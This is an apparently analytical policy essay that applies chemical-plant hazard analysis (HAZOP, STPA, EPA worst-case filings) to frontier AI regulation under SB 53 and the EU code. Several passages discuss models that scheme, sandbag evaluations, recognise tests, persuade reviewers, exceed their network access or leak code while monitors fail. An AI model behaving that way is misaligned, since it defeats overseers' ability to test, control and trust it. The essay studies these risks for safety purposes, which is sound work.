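Hydrofluoric acid shows why the duty is controversial. The acid is extremely toxic, and some refineries have moved to safer alternatives, such as sulphuric acid. But EPA found estimates that modifying or replacing a single unit would cost $50 million to $900 million. The agency estimated that adopting measures under the 2024 rule would cost about $169 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the cost of the whole rule.

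The agency also argues that a safer technology can shift the risk elsewhere, because a substitute chemical or a redesigned process may bring hazards that the team doesn't recognise. A smaller propane tank, for example, does shift risk, because it needs more deliveries and each one could cause a spill. But the rule already accounts for this, since the definition of "practicability" in eCFR includes risks that a new measure would transfer. An owner who can show that the alternative is no safer does not have to adopt it.

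### The same line for an AI test environment

Engineers adapted HAZOP to computer systems in the 1990s, and the format needs little alteration for AI. Developers test what a model can do, including whether it can carry out cyberattacks, inside an isolated set of computers. The model should be able to reach only the systems that the test requires. A team could analyse the boundary of that environment in the same way as the filling line:

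| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | Boundary between the test environment and other networks |
| Intention | The model can reach only the systems in the written test plan |
| Property and guide word | Network access, more |
| Deviation | More network access than intended |
| Causes | Mistake in the configuration; access left over from an earlier test; shared service with wider permissions than the testers knew |
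| Consequences | Model acts on real systems inside or outside the company; test results become unreliable |
| Existing safeguards | List of approved connections; connection logs; person supervising the test |
| Action | Someone outside the test team compares actual access with the plan before each run; any unlisted connection stops the run automatically |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure security |
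| Date | 31 January 2027, or before the next cyberattack test if that is sooner |

The safeguards have much the same weakness as those on the propane tank. The list of approved connections is part of the configuration, which is the first thing that might be wrong. Logs help only if someone reads them in time, and a model can do a great deal before its supervisor works out what has happened.

Unlike propane in a pipe, a capable model that is trying to finish a task may try one route after another. A chemical team can reasonably give a low priority to a fault that would matter only after an unlikely series of events, but an AI team should assume that the model will find any gap in the safeguards, and should concentrate on whether one exists.

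Management of change matters even more for AI than in a chemical plant, because developers often give a model new tools, install a new version or widen its permissions for a particular test. Any of these changes could make the table above wrong. Answering OSHA's five questions for every small change would be tedious, but exempting like-for-like replacements would remove a lot of the work. Developers could then swap a failed server for an identical one without a review, but they would still need one before connecting the model to a new service.

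The EPA's order of preference is useful too. The action in the table combines an active measure with a procedural one, as do most of the safeguards developers describe in public, such as filters, monitoring and usage policies. An inherently safer choice would be to run the test on machines with no outside connection. For a finished model, it would be to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did with human viruses. Neither is always possible, because some tests need a connection and removing a dangerous ability would defeat a test meant to measure it. But requiring a developer to record why it rejected the first two options would at least make it consider them.

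### What SB 53 and the EU code require

SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its published safety framework, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The developer must describe how it

- uses national, international and industry standards;
- sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
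- applies measures to reduce that risk;
- reviews those measures before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- updates the framework, and decides when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
- protects unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure its staff carry out the framework; and
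- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

This covers many subjects, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each one, and the law sets no standard for how good the approach must be. The developer must then comply with its own framework, so a company that promises to record and track every hazard can get into legal trouble if it doesn't. A framework written only in general terms gives the state little to enforce. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch".

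The EU code describes the method in more detail. A developer that signs it agrees to follow a structured process for identifying systemic risks, and must always consider four of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer then has to develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It reports the results for each model to the Commission's AI Office.

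| | OSHA standard | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | One of six, or an equivalent | Developer's choice | Structured process with risk scenarios, but no named method |
| Team | Engineering and operations experts, including an employee who knows the process | No requirement | Qualified evaluators, often including outsiders |
| Register of hazards | Analysis of each process, kept for as long as it runs | None | Risks and scenarios in each model report |
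| Tracked actions | Written schedule and documented outcome for each finding | None | None for individual findings |
| Regular review | Every five years | Framework every year | Framework every year; reports on the most capable models generally every six months |
| Review after a change | Before any change except a like-for-like replacement | New report before or when deploying a "substantially modified" model | New assessment before a materially changed model goes on the market |

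Neither text requires a hazard register in the chemical industry's sense, though the EU's model reports come fairly close. SB 53 defines three broad ways a model might cause a catastrophe: helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading control. It doesn't require anyone to record the specific weaknesses that could lead to one of these, such as leftover network access in a test environment.

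Neither text requires tracked actions, which are probably the most useful thing legislators could take from the OSHA standard. Developers have to describe the measures they apply, and the EU code also has them allocate responsibility for managing risk within the company. But if a test team finds a weakness, neither text requires the company to name a person to fix it and set a deadline. Adding this requirement would cost little, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI could go wrong.

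Workers aren't guaranteed a place in the analysis either. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities, which is valuable but helps only once someone is worried enough to complain. The AI counterparts of plant operators are the people who run tests, maintain monitoring and answer alerts at night. They know which warnings their colleagues have muted and which accounts people share for convenience.

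The EU code's rules on changes are fairly close to chemical practice. When a developer deliberately makes a material change, such as adding capabilities or tools, it has to complete a new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. SB 53 requires a new report after a substantial modification, but the developer decides what is substantial, and the duty applies only when it deploys the model. A change to a model that the company uses only internally might appear in its next quarterly summary for the state, but the changed model could have been running for weeks by then.

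### A method for systems in which nothing breaks

HAZOP works best when an accident begins with a departure from the design, but not all accidents begin that way. PSM Report's *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes an imaginary AI controller at a refinery, instructed to maximise output without exceeding the equipment's limits. It learns to run the equipment just below those limits all the time. It obeys every instruction, but a small upset, such as a sticky valve, could push the process out of control.

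System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant to catch problems like this. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, so they look at the people, teams and computer programs that give instructions and at the information that comes back to them. Companies use STPA in aviation, the car industry, railways and defence.

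*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. Other researchers had used this scenario to sketch a safety argument, so Mylius could check whether STPA found anything they had left out. The published safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify risks, but described no systematic method.

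The analysis has four stages. In the first, Mylius listed the losses that the company wanted to avoid, such as the theft of intellectual property, and 18 hazards that could lead to them. In the second, Mylius drew a diagram showing how control is divided between people and systems, including the agent, the software that monitors it, the human reviewer and the security team.

In the third stage, the analyst takes each instruction in the diagram and considers four ways it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it going for too long or stop it too soon. For example, the security team might never give the order to shut the agent down, or might give it too late. In the fourth stage, the analyst works out why this could happen.

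Mylius found that commercial pressure could delay a shutdown even when all the software works correctly. The security team might notice an attempted leak but let the agent finish an urgent project under closer watch, because managers underestimated the danger or the team lacked the authority to overrule them. Other weaknesses included a human reviewer whom the agent could persuade and a software function that everyone trusted without checking.

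The findings are sensible, and the one about authority is the kind that a company testing only its model would miss. But they aren't strong evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Mylius worked through one scenario and explored four unsafe instructions in detail, without inside information from a developer. The earlier sketch did not try to be complete, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test. Nobody gave the same problem to a second team using HAZOP or an ordinary workshop. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system.

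Cost is a common objection, and Mylius cites some evidence on it from a pilot study at Google. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Reliability is a different problem from a dangerous AI model, and Google published the result itself, but the amount of work would be trivial for a frontier developer. Mylius also recommends that developers publish the method they use in their safety frameworks. That would be a modest change to SB 53, and it would let outsiders see which companies have a method.

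### Safety cases and their critics

Many AI safety researchers prefer another approach, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators adopted the idea in 1965, and it later spread to other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute has made it a research priority, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to it in their frameworks.

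*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) accepts that safety cases could be useful for AI but argues that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the established practice. In established industries, engineers start a safety case early in the design and update it until the system goes out of use. The AI versions mostly address whether to release a finished model, and they rely heavily on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. The paper compares this with aircraft engines, which engineers test before flight but consider safe largely because of the decisions they made while designing them.

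They would like AI developers to consider hazards before and during training as well. A developer might change the training data to limit what a model knows about weapons, or think about the dangers of a new design before building it. They also recommend a hazard log, a running list that links each hazard the organisation must deal with to the actions that will reduce it. The log is similar to OSHA's requirement to track recommendations, but comes from a different branch of safety engineering.

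The paper is weaker on how close developers already are to keeping hazard logs. Feakins and colleagues think developers are in some ways well placed to keep them, because they publish test results, blog posts and system cards (long reports on a new model's abilities and risks). But a system card describes a model around the time of its release, and usually doesn't name the person responsible for each remaining problem or give a date for solving it. The critique also relies on published writing, so it doesn't show how much work developers do in private.

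A safety case and a hazard analysis also differ in purpose, because people write a safety case to show that a system is safe, whereas a HAZOP team looks for ways it could fail. When a company wants to release a model, writing the safety case can easily become a search for supporting evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning documents that approve a decision somebody has already made. A good safety case should therefore start from a separate hazard analysis, preferably done by people who don't have to argue for the release.

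### When nobody can list what a model might do

All these methods come from fields where engineers understand the hazards fairly well, which is the most serious reason to doubt that they will work for AI. A chemical team can look up propane's boiling point and calculate how fast the pressure will rise, so it can be reasonably sure that its list of deviations covers most of what could happen. Nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose model, and two abilities that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together.

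Testing doesn't fully solve this, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A pressure gauge can be wrong, but its reading doesn't change because an inspector is looking at it. Feakins and colleagues cite 2025 work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Their training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but the researchers also found that the trained models recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement.

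The usual reply is that HAZOP and STPA are qualitative. Calculating a probability from a fault tree requires failure rates, and nobody has good ones for new AI models. A HAZOP team only has to agree that a deviation is possible and that its consequences would be serious. OSHA's standard also requires only a qualitative evaluation of what would happen if controls failed. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate basis for an analysis when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Feakins and colleagues similarly expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

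Feakins and colleagues also show that the usual way of calculating risk can fail in extreme cases. Engineers usually combine the probability of harm with its severity, but if a model has even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, the severity is effectively infinite and so is the risk. British regulators generally require companies to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle helps, but it is hard to see how it could in the extreme case, since no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm.

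The reply about qualitative methods is correct but limited, and it is strongest for a model's surroundings. The HAZOP line about network access doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do, because the team can assume that the model might do anything its access allows and then limit that access. Staff can also find out who has the authority to stop a test, who reads the logs and whether anyone has checked the approved list without predicting the model's behaviour, because these are facts about the company.

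It is much less convincing for harm that a model could do through ordinary, intended use. If millions of people can talk to a model, limiting its network access won't stop it from giving one of them useful advice about a biological weapon. The developer has to know whether the model can give such advice. The guide words in a HAZOP might remind the team to consider the question, but answering it requires tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

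Chemical engineers don't always know their hazards either. In 2007 a runaway reaction destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Jacksonville, Florida, and killed four people. The owners had made the same product many times without recognising that the reaction could run away if the cooling failed. Such ignorance is less common in chemistry than in AI, but the standard still requires a team to analyse what it can and keep the analysis up to date.

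An AI team could deal with its greater uncertainty by recording its assumptions. If a safeguard is adequate only because the model can't yet carry out a certain kind of attack, the entry should include that assumption, the test that supports it, and the date by which a named person must repeat the test. Under the EU code, developers are already expected to guard against models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, so the entry could also record how the testers checked for this. When a later model passes a test that an earlier one failed, the company could look up every safeguard that depended on the old result.

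## Filing the plan and deciding who may read it

The full hazard analysis stays at the plant, but the owner sends the EPA a risk management plan with fixed headings so that officials can compare plants. The plan includes an estimate of how far the worst accident could reach and a list of the plant's past accidents. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules make AI developers publish anything equivalent. People have long argued over how much of a plant's plan the public should see. Congress restricted access to the worst-case estimates in 1999, and since then the EPA has opened other parts of the plan, closed them and proposed reopening some.

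### What the owner files

One plan covers every process on the site that holds more than a threshold quantity. eCFR's *Risk Management Plan*, the current text of this part of the rule, requires seven parts:

| Part | What the owner reports |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | A short description of the site, its chemicals, its prevention and emergency measures, its recent accidents and any planned safety improvements |
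| Registration | Location, owner, 24-hour emergency contact, each chemical and the largest amount held, number of full-time employees, date of the last government safety inspection |
| Offsite consequence analysis | A worst-case release and, for Programs 2 and 3, more likely "alternative" releases, with the quantity, the distance reached and who is within it |
| Five-year accident history | Releases that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage on site, or known harm, evacuation or sheltering outside it |
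| Prevention programme | Main hazards and controls, date of the latest hazard analysis and (for Program 3) its method, and dates for training, maintenance, audits and investigations |
| Emergency response | Whether the site's own staff respond to a release, local contacts, dates of exercises |
| Certification | A signed statement that the plan is true, accurate and complete, as far as the signer knows after reasonable inquiry |

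The prevention part consists mostly of dates and short lists. An official can use these to identify a plant whose analysis is out of date, but not one whose analysis is poor.

The accident history is more informative. For each release, the owner reports the date, the duration, the chemical and estimated quantity, the weather, the harm on and off the site, what triggered it, and any changes the company made afterwards. A reader can therefore see whether a plant keeps having the same kind of accident.

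Owners can keep some of the plan confidential as a trade secret, including the name and quantity of a chemical. They can't withhold the accident history, how far a worst-case release could reach, or the number of people within that distance. Owners who claim confidentiality must send the EPA both the full plan and a redacted copy, justify each deletion, and replace any hidden chemical name with a general class.

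The owner must update the plan at least every five years. Some events bring the deadline forward:

- By the day a new chemical first exceeds its threshold, the owner must add it to the plan.
- Within six months of a change that requires a new hazard analysis or moves a process to a different programme level, the owner must submit an update. The same applies to a change that could double or halve the distance in the offsite consequence analysis.
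- Within six months of a reportable accident, the owner must add it to the accident history.
- Within one month of a change in the emergency contact, the owner must correct it.

If the EPA adds a substance to its list, owners who hold it have three years to file.

### The worst case for a propane tank

The EPA fixes most of the assumptions behind the worst case, so owners can't make their plants look safer by choosing mild ones. Under the rules in eCFR, the owner must assume that the largest amount in any single tank or pipe escapes, whatever the cause and however unlikely. For a toxic gas, the owner must assume that it escapes at ground level over ten minutes, normally in a light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which keep the cloud concentrated. For a flammable gas, the owner must assume that it forms a cloud and explodes.

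The owner may count passive protection, such as a wall around a tank, if it would survive the accident. Alarms, automatic valves and emergency crews don't count. Such safeguards can all be out of action at once, as they were at Bhopal.

The owner then works out how far away the release could still cause serious injury. For a toxic gas this depends on its concentration in the air, for example 3 parts per million for chlorine. For an explosion it depends on the blast, and the limit is a pressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi) above normal. According to EPA's *References for Consequence Analysis Methods* (1999), a blast of that strength shatters windows and partly demolishes houses, and flying glass can cut people. The same document gives a formula for the distance:

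D = 17 × (0.1 × W × HC / HC_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres and W is the weight of the fuel in kilograms. HC is the heat a kilogram of the fuel gives off when it burns, and HC_TNT is the heat a kilogram of TNT gives off when it explodes. The formula converts the fuel into an equivalent weight of TNT, assuming that 10% of the fuel's energy goes into the blast. It uses a cube root because the blast spreads in three dimensions, and 17 is the constant for a pressure of 1 psi.

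Suppose the propane depot from the HAZOP example sells to other distributors, so the exemption for retailers doesn't apply. Its tank holds 100,000 pounds, or 45,359 kilograms. The EPA's figures for the energy released are 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram for propane and 4,680 for TNT.

1. Propane gives off 46,333 / 4,680 = 9.90 times as much heat as the same weight of TNT.
2. The blast is equivalent to 0.1 × 45,359 × 9.90, or about 44,900 kilograms of TNT.
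3. The cube root of 44,900 is about 35.5.
4. Multiplying by 17 gives a distance of about 604 metres.

The EPA's separate version of the formula, in pounds and miles, gives the same answer, about three-eighths of a mile. The owner draws a circle of that radius around the tank, estimates how many people live inside it, and notes any schools, hospitals, prisons, parks and large workplaces.

The distance grows with the cube root of the tank's size, so it changes slowly. Halving the tank's size cuts the distance by only a fifth, to 480 metres, but cuts the area of the circle by more than a third. The depot would need eight times as much propane in one tank to double the distance. The duty to revise the analysis when the distance doubles is therefore weak for explosions, though such a large change would normally require a new hazard review, and so a new plan.

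The calculation also relies on a safeguard that might fail. A common 30,000-gallon tank holds about 100,000 pounds of propane when it is 80% full, and the rule allows the owner to take account of a written limit on filling. But the depot's HAZOP was about overfilling, which would breach that limit. A completely full tank would hold about 125,000 pounds and give a distance of 651 metres, so in this case overfilling would make little difference to the distance.

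### What the distance is for

The worst-case distance is mainly for comparing plants. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) suggests that local emergency planners use differences in distance to decide which plants need attention first. But the agency "strongly urges" communities and companies not to rely on worst-case results when they plan for an emergency. It recommends using the alternative scenarios, such as a split hose or a leaking valve. The owner can assume typical weather in these scenarios and account for active safeguards that would still work.

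The worst case usually overstates the likely harm. A tank's contents seldom escape all at once, and even if they did, much of the propane would probably be too dilute or too concentrated to explode. The worst case also assumes that 10% of the energy goes into the blast, which is the top of the 1% to 10% range the EPA found for most major cloud explosions. At 1%, the depot's distance would be about 280 metres. For toxic gases, the circle covers every direction, although the wind would carry the cloud in only one of them.

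The estimates for toxic gases are also much less certain at long range. The EPA's tables go up to 25 miles, but the agency describes estimates beyond about six to ten miles as very coarse because hardly any measurements exist to check them against. Owners can use other models, which sometimes give considerably different results.

An actual accident can be much smaller than the worst case, as happened at a refinery in Philadelphia. According to Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), the worst case in the refinery's plan was a release of 143,262 pounds of hydrofluoric acid in ten minutes, which would travel more than seven miles and potentially affect over a million people. When part of the refinery exploded in June 2019, about 5,200 pounds escaped. An operator had quickly drained most of the acid into a separate vessel, the kind of active safeguard that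 worst-case scenarios exclude. Many people living nearby had not known about the danger, although the company had already reported it to the EPA.

Earthjustice also cites an EPA estimate that 177 million Americans, more than half the population, live inside at least one worst-case circle. The circles don't account for probability, so living inside one doesn't necessarily mean facing a serious risk.

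The worst-case scenario can also understate the possible damage. It covers only one tank or pipe, so a fire that spreads to several tanks could do more harm. It also covers only listed substances, so West Fertilizer's scenario left out the ammonium nitrate that exploded.

### Who may read the worst case

The EPA intended to put the plans online in 1999, including their worst-case scenarios. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would show terrorists where an attack would hurt the most people. That August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the offsite consequence analysis and called for studies of the risks and benefits of publication.

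According to the EPA's summary of two studies from 2000, the Justice Department found that collecting the data in one place could help criminals choose targets, even if each item was already public. The EPA found that publishing the plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. The compromise was a set of federal reading rooms, where people can look at paper copies and take notes but can't photocopy them. A visitor may see the worst-case accident scenarios for up to ten plants a year anywhere in the country, plus those for any plant where such an accident could reach the area where the visitor lives or works.

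Even large states have few of these rooms, and most are far from the plants. The EPA also has an online service that shows whether an address is inside a worst-case circle without naming the plant. But EPA's *Inclusion of release scenarios in executive summary* explains that owners still had to describe the worst cases in their public executive summaries until the agency dropped the requirement in 2004.

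Later disputes have mostly been about the rest of the plan, which Congress did not restrict. In 2017 the EPA required owners to give chemical and accident information to anyone who asked, but it repealed the requirement in 2019, citing security. The 2024 rule restored it, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. The EPA chose six miles because about 90% of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are that long or shorter. Owners must answer within 45 days, provide translations on request, and disclose certain safety recommendations they rejected, with their reasons.

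Owners have until May 2027 to comply with this part of the 2024 rule, but the EPA may repeal it before then. Its February 2026 proposal would end requests to individual plants. Instead, the agency would publish the names of chemicals, safety data sheets, accident histories, emergency information and planned exercises on its website. The site would not include a map or the rejected recommendations, and people could search it only by county or plant name. A lawsuit against the 2024 rule by Oklahoma and others is on hold while the agency decides, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*.

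The EPA has already run such a website, with a map. The site launched on 1 March 2024, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025), and the agency took it down in April 2025. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds. The site never included the worst-case data. The EPA lists the tool as offline while the agency makes changes, and stopped taking comments on those changes on 11 May 2026.

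The information remained available after the site was taken down. Volunteers at the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) had copied the plans in late 2024, and EDGI's *Risk Management Plans* lets anyone search them. In April 2026, the EPA released an updated database, without the worst cases, in response to a freedom-of-information request. A determined attacker could use either source to make a new map. Taking down the site is most likely to deter ordinary residents who wanted to look up a nearby plant.

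There is little evidence that publishing this information has led to attacks. In 2024 the EPA cited a study of 84 deliberate acts against chemical and petrochemical sites, which found no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s. In 2026 the agency acknowledged that it had no new data linking publication to crime. But the worst cases have been hard to obtain for most of that time, so this doesn't prove that publishing them would be safe.

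The evidence for benefits is also fairly limited. The agency cites reviews which found that people who receive information before a disaster know more about what to do and are more likely to say they would do it. The reviews covered many kinds of emergency and don't show that publishing plans has prevented accidents or injuries.

Cost is a weak objection to the 2024 rule. The EPA estimated that the rule's information requirements would cost owners $12.8 million a year, or about $1,100 for each of roughly 12,000 sites. EDGI (2026) calls the burden negligible compared with the companies' revenues. Still, the agency has a reasonable case for replacing individual requests with a website. Under the 2024 rule, residents have to show that they spend time near the plant, and for five years the owner must keep a record of who asked. Some people, especially those who work at the plant, may not want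 to be on that list. A public website avoids this problem as long as it is online.

### What AI developers file

AI developers send much less to governments. In California, their main duty is to publish documents on their own websites.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | Everything except redactions |
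| SB 53 report on a new model | Anyone, on the developer's website | Everything except redactions |
| SB 53 summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| EU notification that a model has crossed the threshold | European Commission | The model's name, on a list that the Commission must publish |
| EU framework and model reports, under the code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | A summary, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

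The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also rely on published documents, but the White House accord's four layers of control do not include a public filing.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer's report on a new model must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no standard form, so anyone comparing two developers has to find the equivalent passages in long documents with different headings.

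Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. But they don't have to send the original to the state, so California, unlike the EPA, usually sees no more than the public does and can't easily judge whether a redaction was justified. Legislators could correct this by requiring developers to submit the original in confidence.

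California does receive the summaries of risk from internal use, but its public records law doesn't apply to them. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before announcing it, and the summary might be the only account of the model's dangers that anyone outside the company receives. Some secrecy is justified, because the summaries could show thieves which company has a model worth stealing. But California could, without helping thieves, publish how many summaries it receives and whether they arrived on time.

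The EU's system is closer to the EPA's. A developer that follows the code gives the AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Officials can read things that the developer leaves out of any public summary. But the developer largely decides whether a public summary is necessary, whereas American chemical law makes most of the plan available unless Congress or a valid trade secret claim restricts it.

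SB 53 is stricter than chemical law about keeping documents current. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days, while the owner of a chemical plant often has six months. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it doesn't require a named person to certify each document. Signing takes almost no effort, and a manager who has to sign is more likely to ask the engineers whether the document is true.

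### Why no developer has to state a worst case or an incident history

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a worst case in the EPA's sense. California asks developers for the results of their own assessments, and they choose the scenarios. The EU code does require risk scenarios but doesn't set common assumptions for them, such as that monitoring has failed. One company's "severe" scenario may be much milder than another's.

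They don't require a published incident history either. Developers report serious incidents to California or the AI Office, and from 2027 California will publish an anonymised annual summary. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers can't look up how many incidents each has had, whereas a resident of a town with two chemical plants can in principle obtain both accident histories, though the EPA has recently made this harder.

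An incident history would transfer easily to AI, because a developer can list what has already gone wrong without predicting what a model will do. A list covering the previous three years would probably be long enough, given how quickly models change. For each incident, the list could give the date, the model, the harm, the cause if known, and what the developer changed afterwards, much as the chemical version does.

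The main difficulty is that a careful developer would probably have the longest list of incidents. A chemical release that kills someone or forces a neighbourhood to evacuate is hard to miss, but an AI agent's use of a password it shouldn't have may go unnoticed unless someone checks the logs. If customers simply counted incidents, developers would have a reason to check less often. Including how the company discovered each incident would help, since ten problems that its own staff caught early may be a better sign than two that its customers found.

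### Whether AI has a distance or a dose

A worst-case calculation is harder to apply to AI. The EPA's works because a blast weakens with distance and a gas spreads out until it is too thin to do serious harm, but a stolen AI model works just as well 5,000 miles away.

The nearest thing to a distance may be the number of computer systems that a model could reach during a test or while working inside the company. Security engineers already use the phrase "blast radius" for this. A regulator could fix the assumptions in the same way as the EPA:

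| EPA's worst case | Possible worst case for an AI test |
|---|---|
| The largest amount in one tank or pipe | The most capable model in the test, with every tool and password available to it |
| Ignore cause and probability | Assume that the model misuses all of them, however well it behaved in earlier tests |
| A toxic gas escapes over ten minutes | The model keeps going until the next time a person is certain to check |
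| Count only passive protection | Count physical separation from other networks, but not monitoring, automatic shutdown or the model's training to refuse |
| Distance to 1 psi | Systems that the model could enter or change |
| People inside the circle | People whose data or essential services depend on those systems |

Suppose a test gives a model access to 30 servers, one of which holds a password for a cloud account with 2,000 other machines. The developer would have to report 2,030 systems. If the developer removed the password and blocked any other route to the account, the figure would fall to 30. The developer would therefore have a reason to reduce the hazard, just as the owner of a chemical plant has a reason to keep a smaller stock of dangerous chemicals.

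This measure would work poorly for tests connected to the internet. A model that is good at finding software flaws may not need the password, so the developer would have to count every system the model could connect to. If the test environment has any route to the internet, that count might be in the millions. Most developers with connected tests would then report similarly enormous figures, and the regulator could learn little from them about which test was more dangerous. The EPA's distances are useful partly because they vary from 0.1 to 25 miles. The AI measure would still distinguish well between isolated tests, and a regulator could use it to decide which tests to ask about.

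Dose is a better comparison than distance for dangerous information. Researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then measure how much further the first group gets with a task related to biological weapons. They call the difference "uplift". For a worst-case result, they would test the model without its safeguards, as some developers already do.

But uplift has no agreed limit, whereas toxicologists have agreed on limits for many chemicals. If a model raises a novice's chance of completing one difficult laboratory step from 10% to 20%, experts can reasonably disagree about how much closer that person is to a weapon. SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own thresholds. A regulator could still require developers to use the same tests and report the scores in the same form. It would then know which model gave more help, even without an agreed limit.

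The number of people who use a model is easy to report and would be useful, because a rare failure matters more if it could happen in any of a billion conversations. This figure is more like the number of people inside the EPA's circle than the distance, and it doesn't measure how badly any user could be hurt.

### Which facts to withhold

The chemical dispute suggests two questions to ask before publishing a fact about AI. How much would it help an attacker who could not easily learn it elsewhere? Could anyone else use it to protect themselves or put pressure on the company?

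Some details clearly should not be made public, including the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards, a model's correct answers to questions about weapons, the patterns that monitoring software detects, and how a company guards its unreleased models. Most readers would need only a short description of the problem.

Other facts would help the public much more than attackers. They include the number of past incidents, the date of the last hazard analysis, whether an outside assessor disagreed with the company, and whether the company has missed its own deadline for fixing a weakness. Companies may find these facts embarrassing, but SB 53 does not allow redaction on that ground.

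Test results on dangerous abilities are harder to classify because, like the worst-case distances, they are useful to both attackers and the public. Attackers can use them to find the model that would help them most, while everyone else can see which company needs watching. Attackers can learn much of this anyway by trying a model that is already on sale, so the case for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models, at least for the details.

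The public would also use information about AI differently. Someone who lives near a chlorine tank can learn when to stay indoors and close the windows, but most people have no similar way to protect themselves from a dangerous AI model. The main users would be customers, researchers, journalists and legislators, who could press the company to change. Warnings about a model's hacking ability are an exception, because hospitals and software companies can use them to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model.

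A regulator can show sensitive data to some outsiders without publishing it online. The 1999 law also provided for qualified researchers, including some from public interest groups, to see the worst-case data as long as they did not pass it on. An AI regulator could give the unredacted reports on similar terms to approved researchers, who could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

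Secrecy about AI can often be temporary. A chemical plant stays in the same place for decades, so information about how far its worst-case release could reach remains useful to an attacker, but developers can fix many software weaknesses within weeks. A law could require them to publish a redacted passage once they have fixed the weakness it describes, or after a year, unless the regulator agrees that publishing it would still be dangerous.

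## Checking the filings and measuring whether accidents fell

The EPA receives risk management plans but does not approve them, so a careless owner can file a plan that looks good even if the plant is dangerous. Any checking comes later, through the owner's audits, occasional government inspections and, if a 2024 rule survives, outside audits after an accident. In Britain and the EU, the regulator has to assess what the operator submits. There is little good evidence on how much any of these systems has reduced accidents, partly because the EPA keeps changing its rules before anyone can measure their effect.

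### Self-audits, inspections and fines

OSHA and the EPA both require owners to audit their own compliance at least every three years. According to the EPA, the RMP rule requires at least one auditor to know the process. The owner must write up the findings, record a response to each, correct any deficiencies and keep the two latest reports. The auditors can be the plant's own employees, and the risk management plan gives the audit's date but not its findings. The EPA believes some owners still do these audits badly, and both it and the CSB have named poor audits as one reason past accidents were so severe.

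Government inspections are rare. EPA (2015) gives a target for fiscal 2013 of inspecting at least 4% of the plants in each region, or one visit every 25 years. The pace in fiscal 2024 was slower. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* counts 133 inspections in the first nine months, a rate that would cover about 1.5% of plants in a full year, or each plant once every 65 years. For fiscal 2025 the EPA reports 472 "compliance monitoring activities", but these include work under other laws, so the figures aren't comparable. States can take over the programme and inspect plants themselves, but only nine had done so as of EHS Today's *EPA Inspector General* (2009).

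EPA Office of Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, found that inspectors had not always gone to the most dangerous plants first, which makes the low average matter more. The EPA had never inspected 296 of the high-risk plants it was responsible for, and at 151 of these a worst-case accident could affect 100,000 people or more. Uninspected high-risk plants were more than five times as likely to have an accident as uninspected lower-risk ones, so the agency had a workable way to choose which plants to inspect first. The watchdog also told the EPA to look for plants that held regulated chemicals but had never filed a plan.

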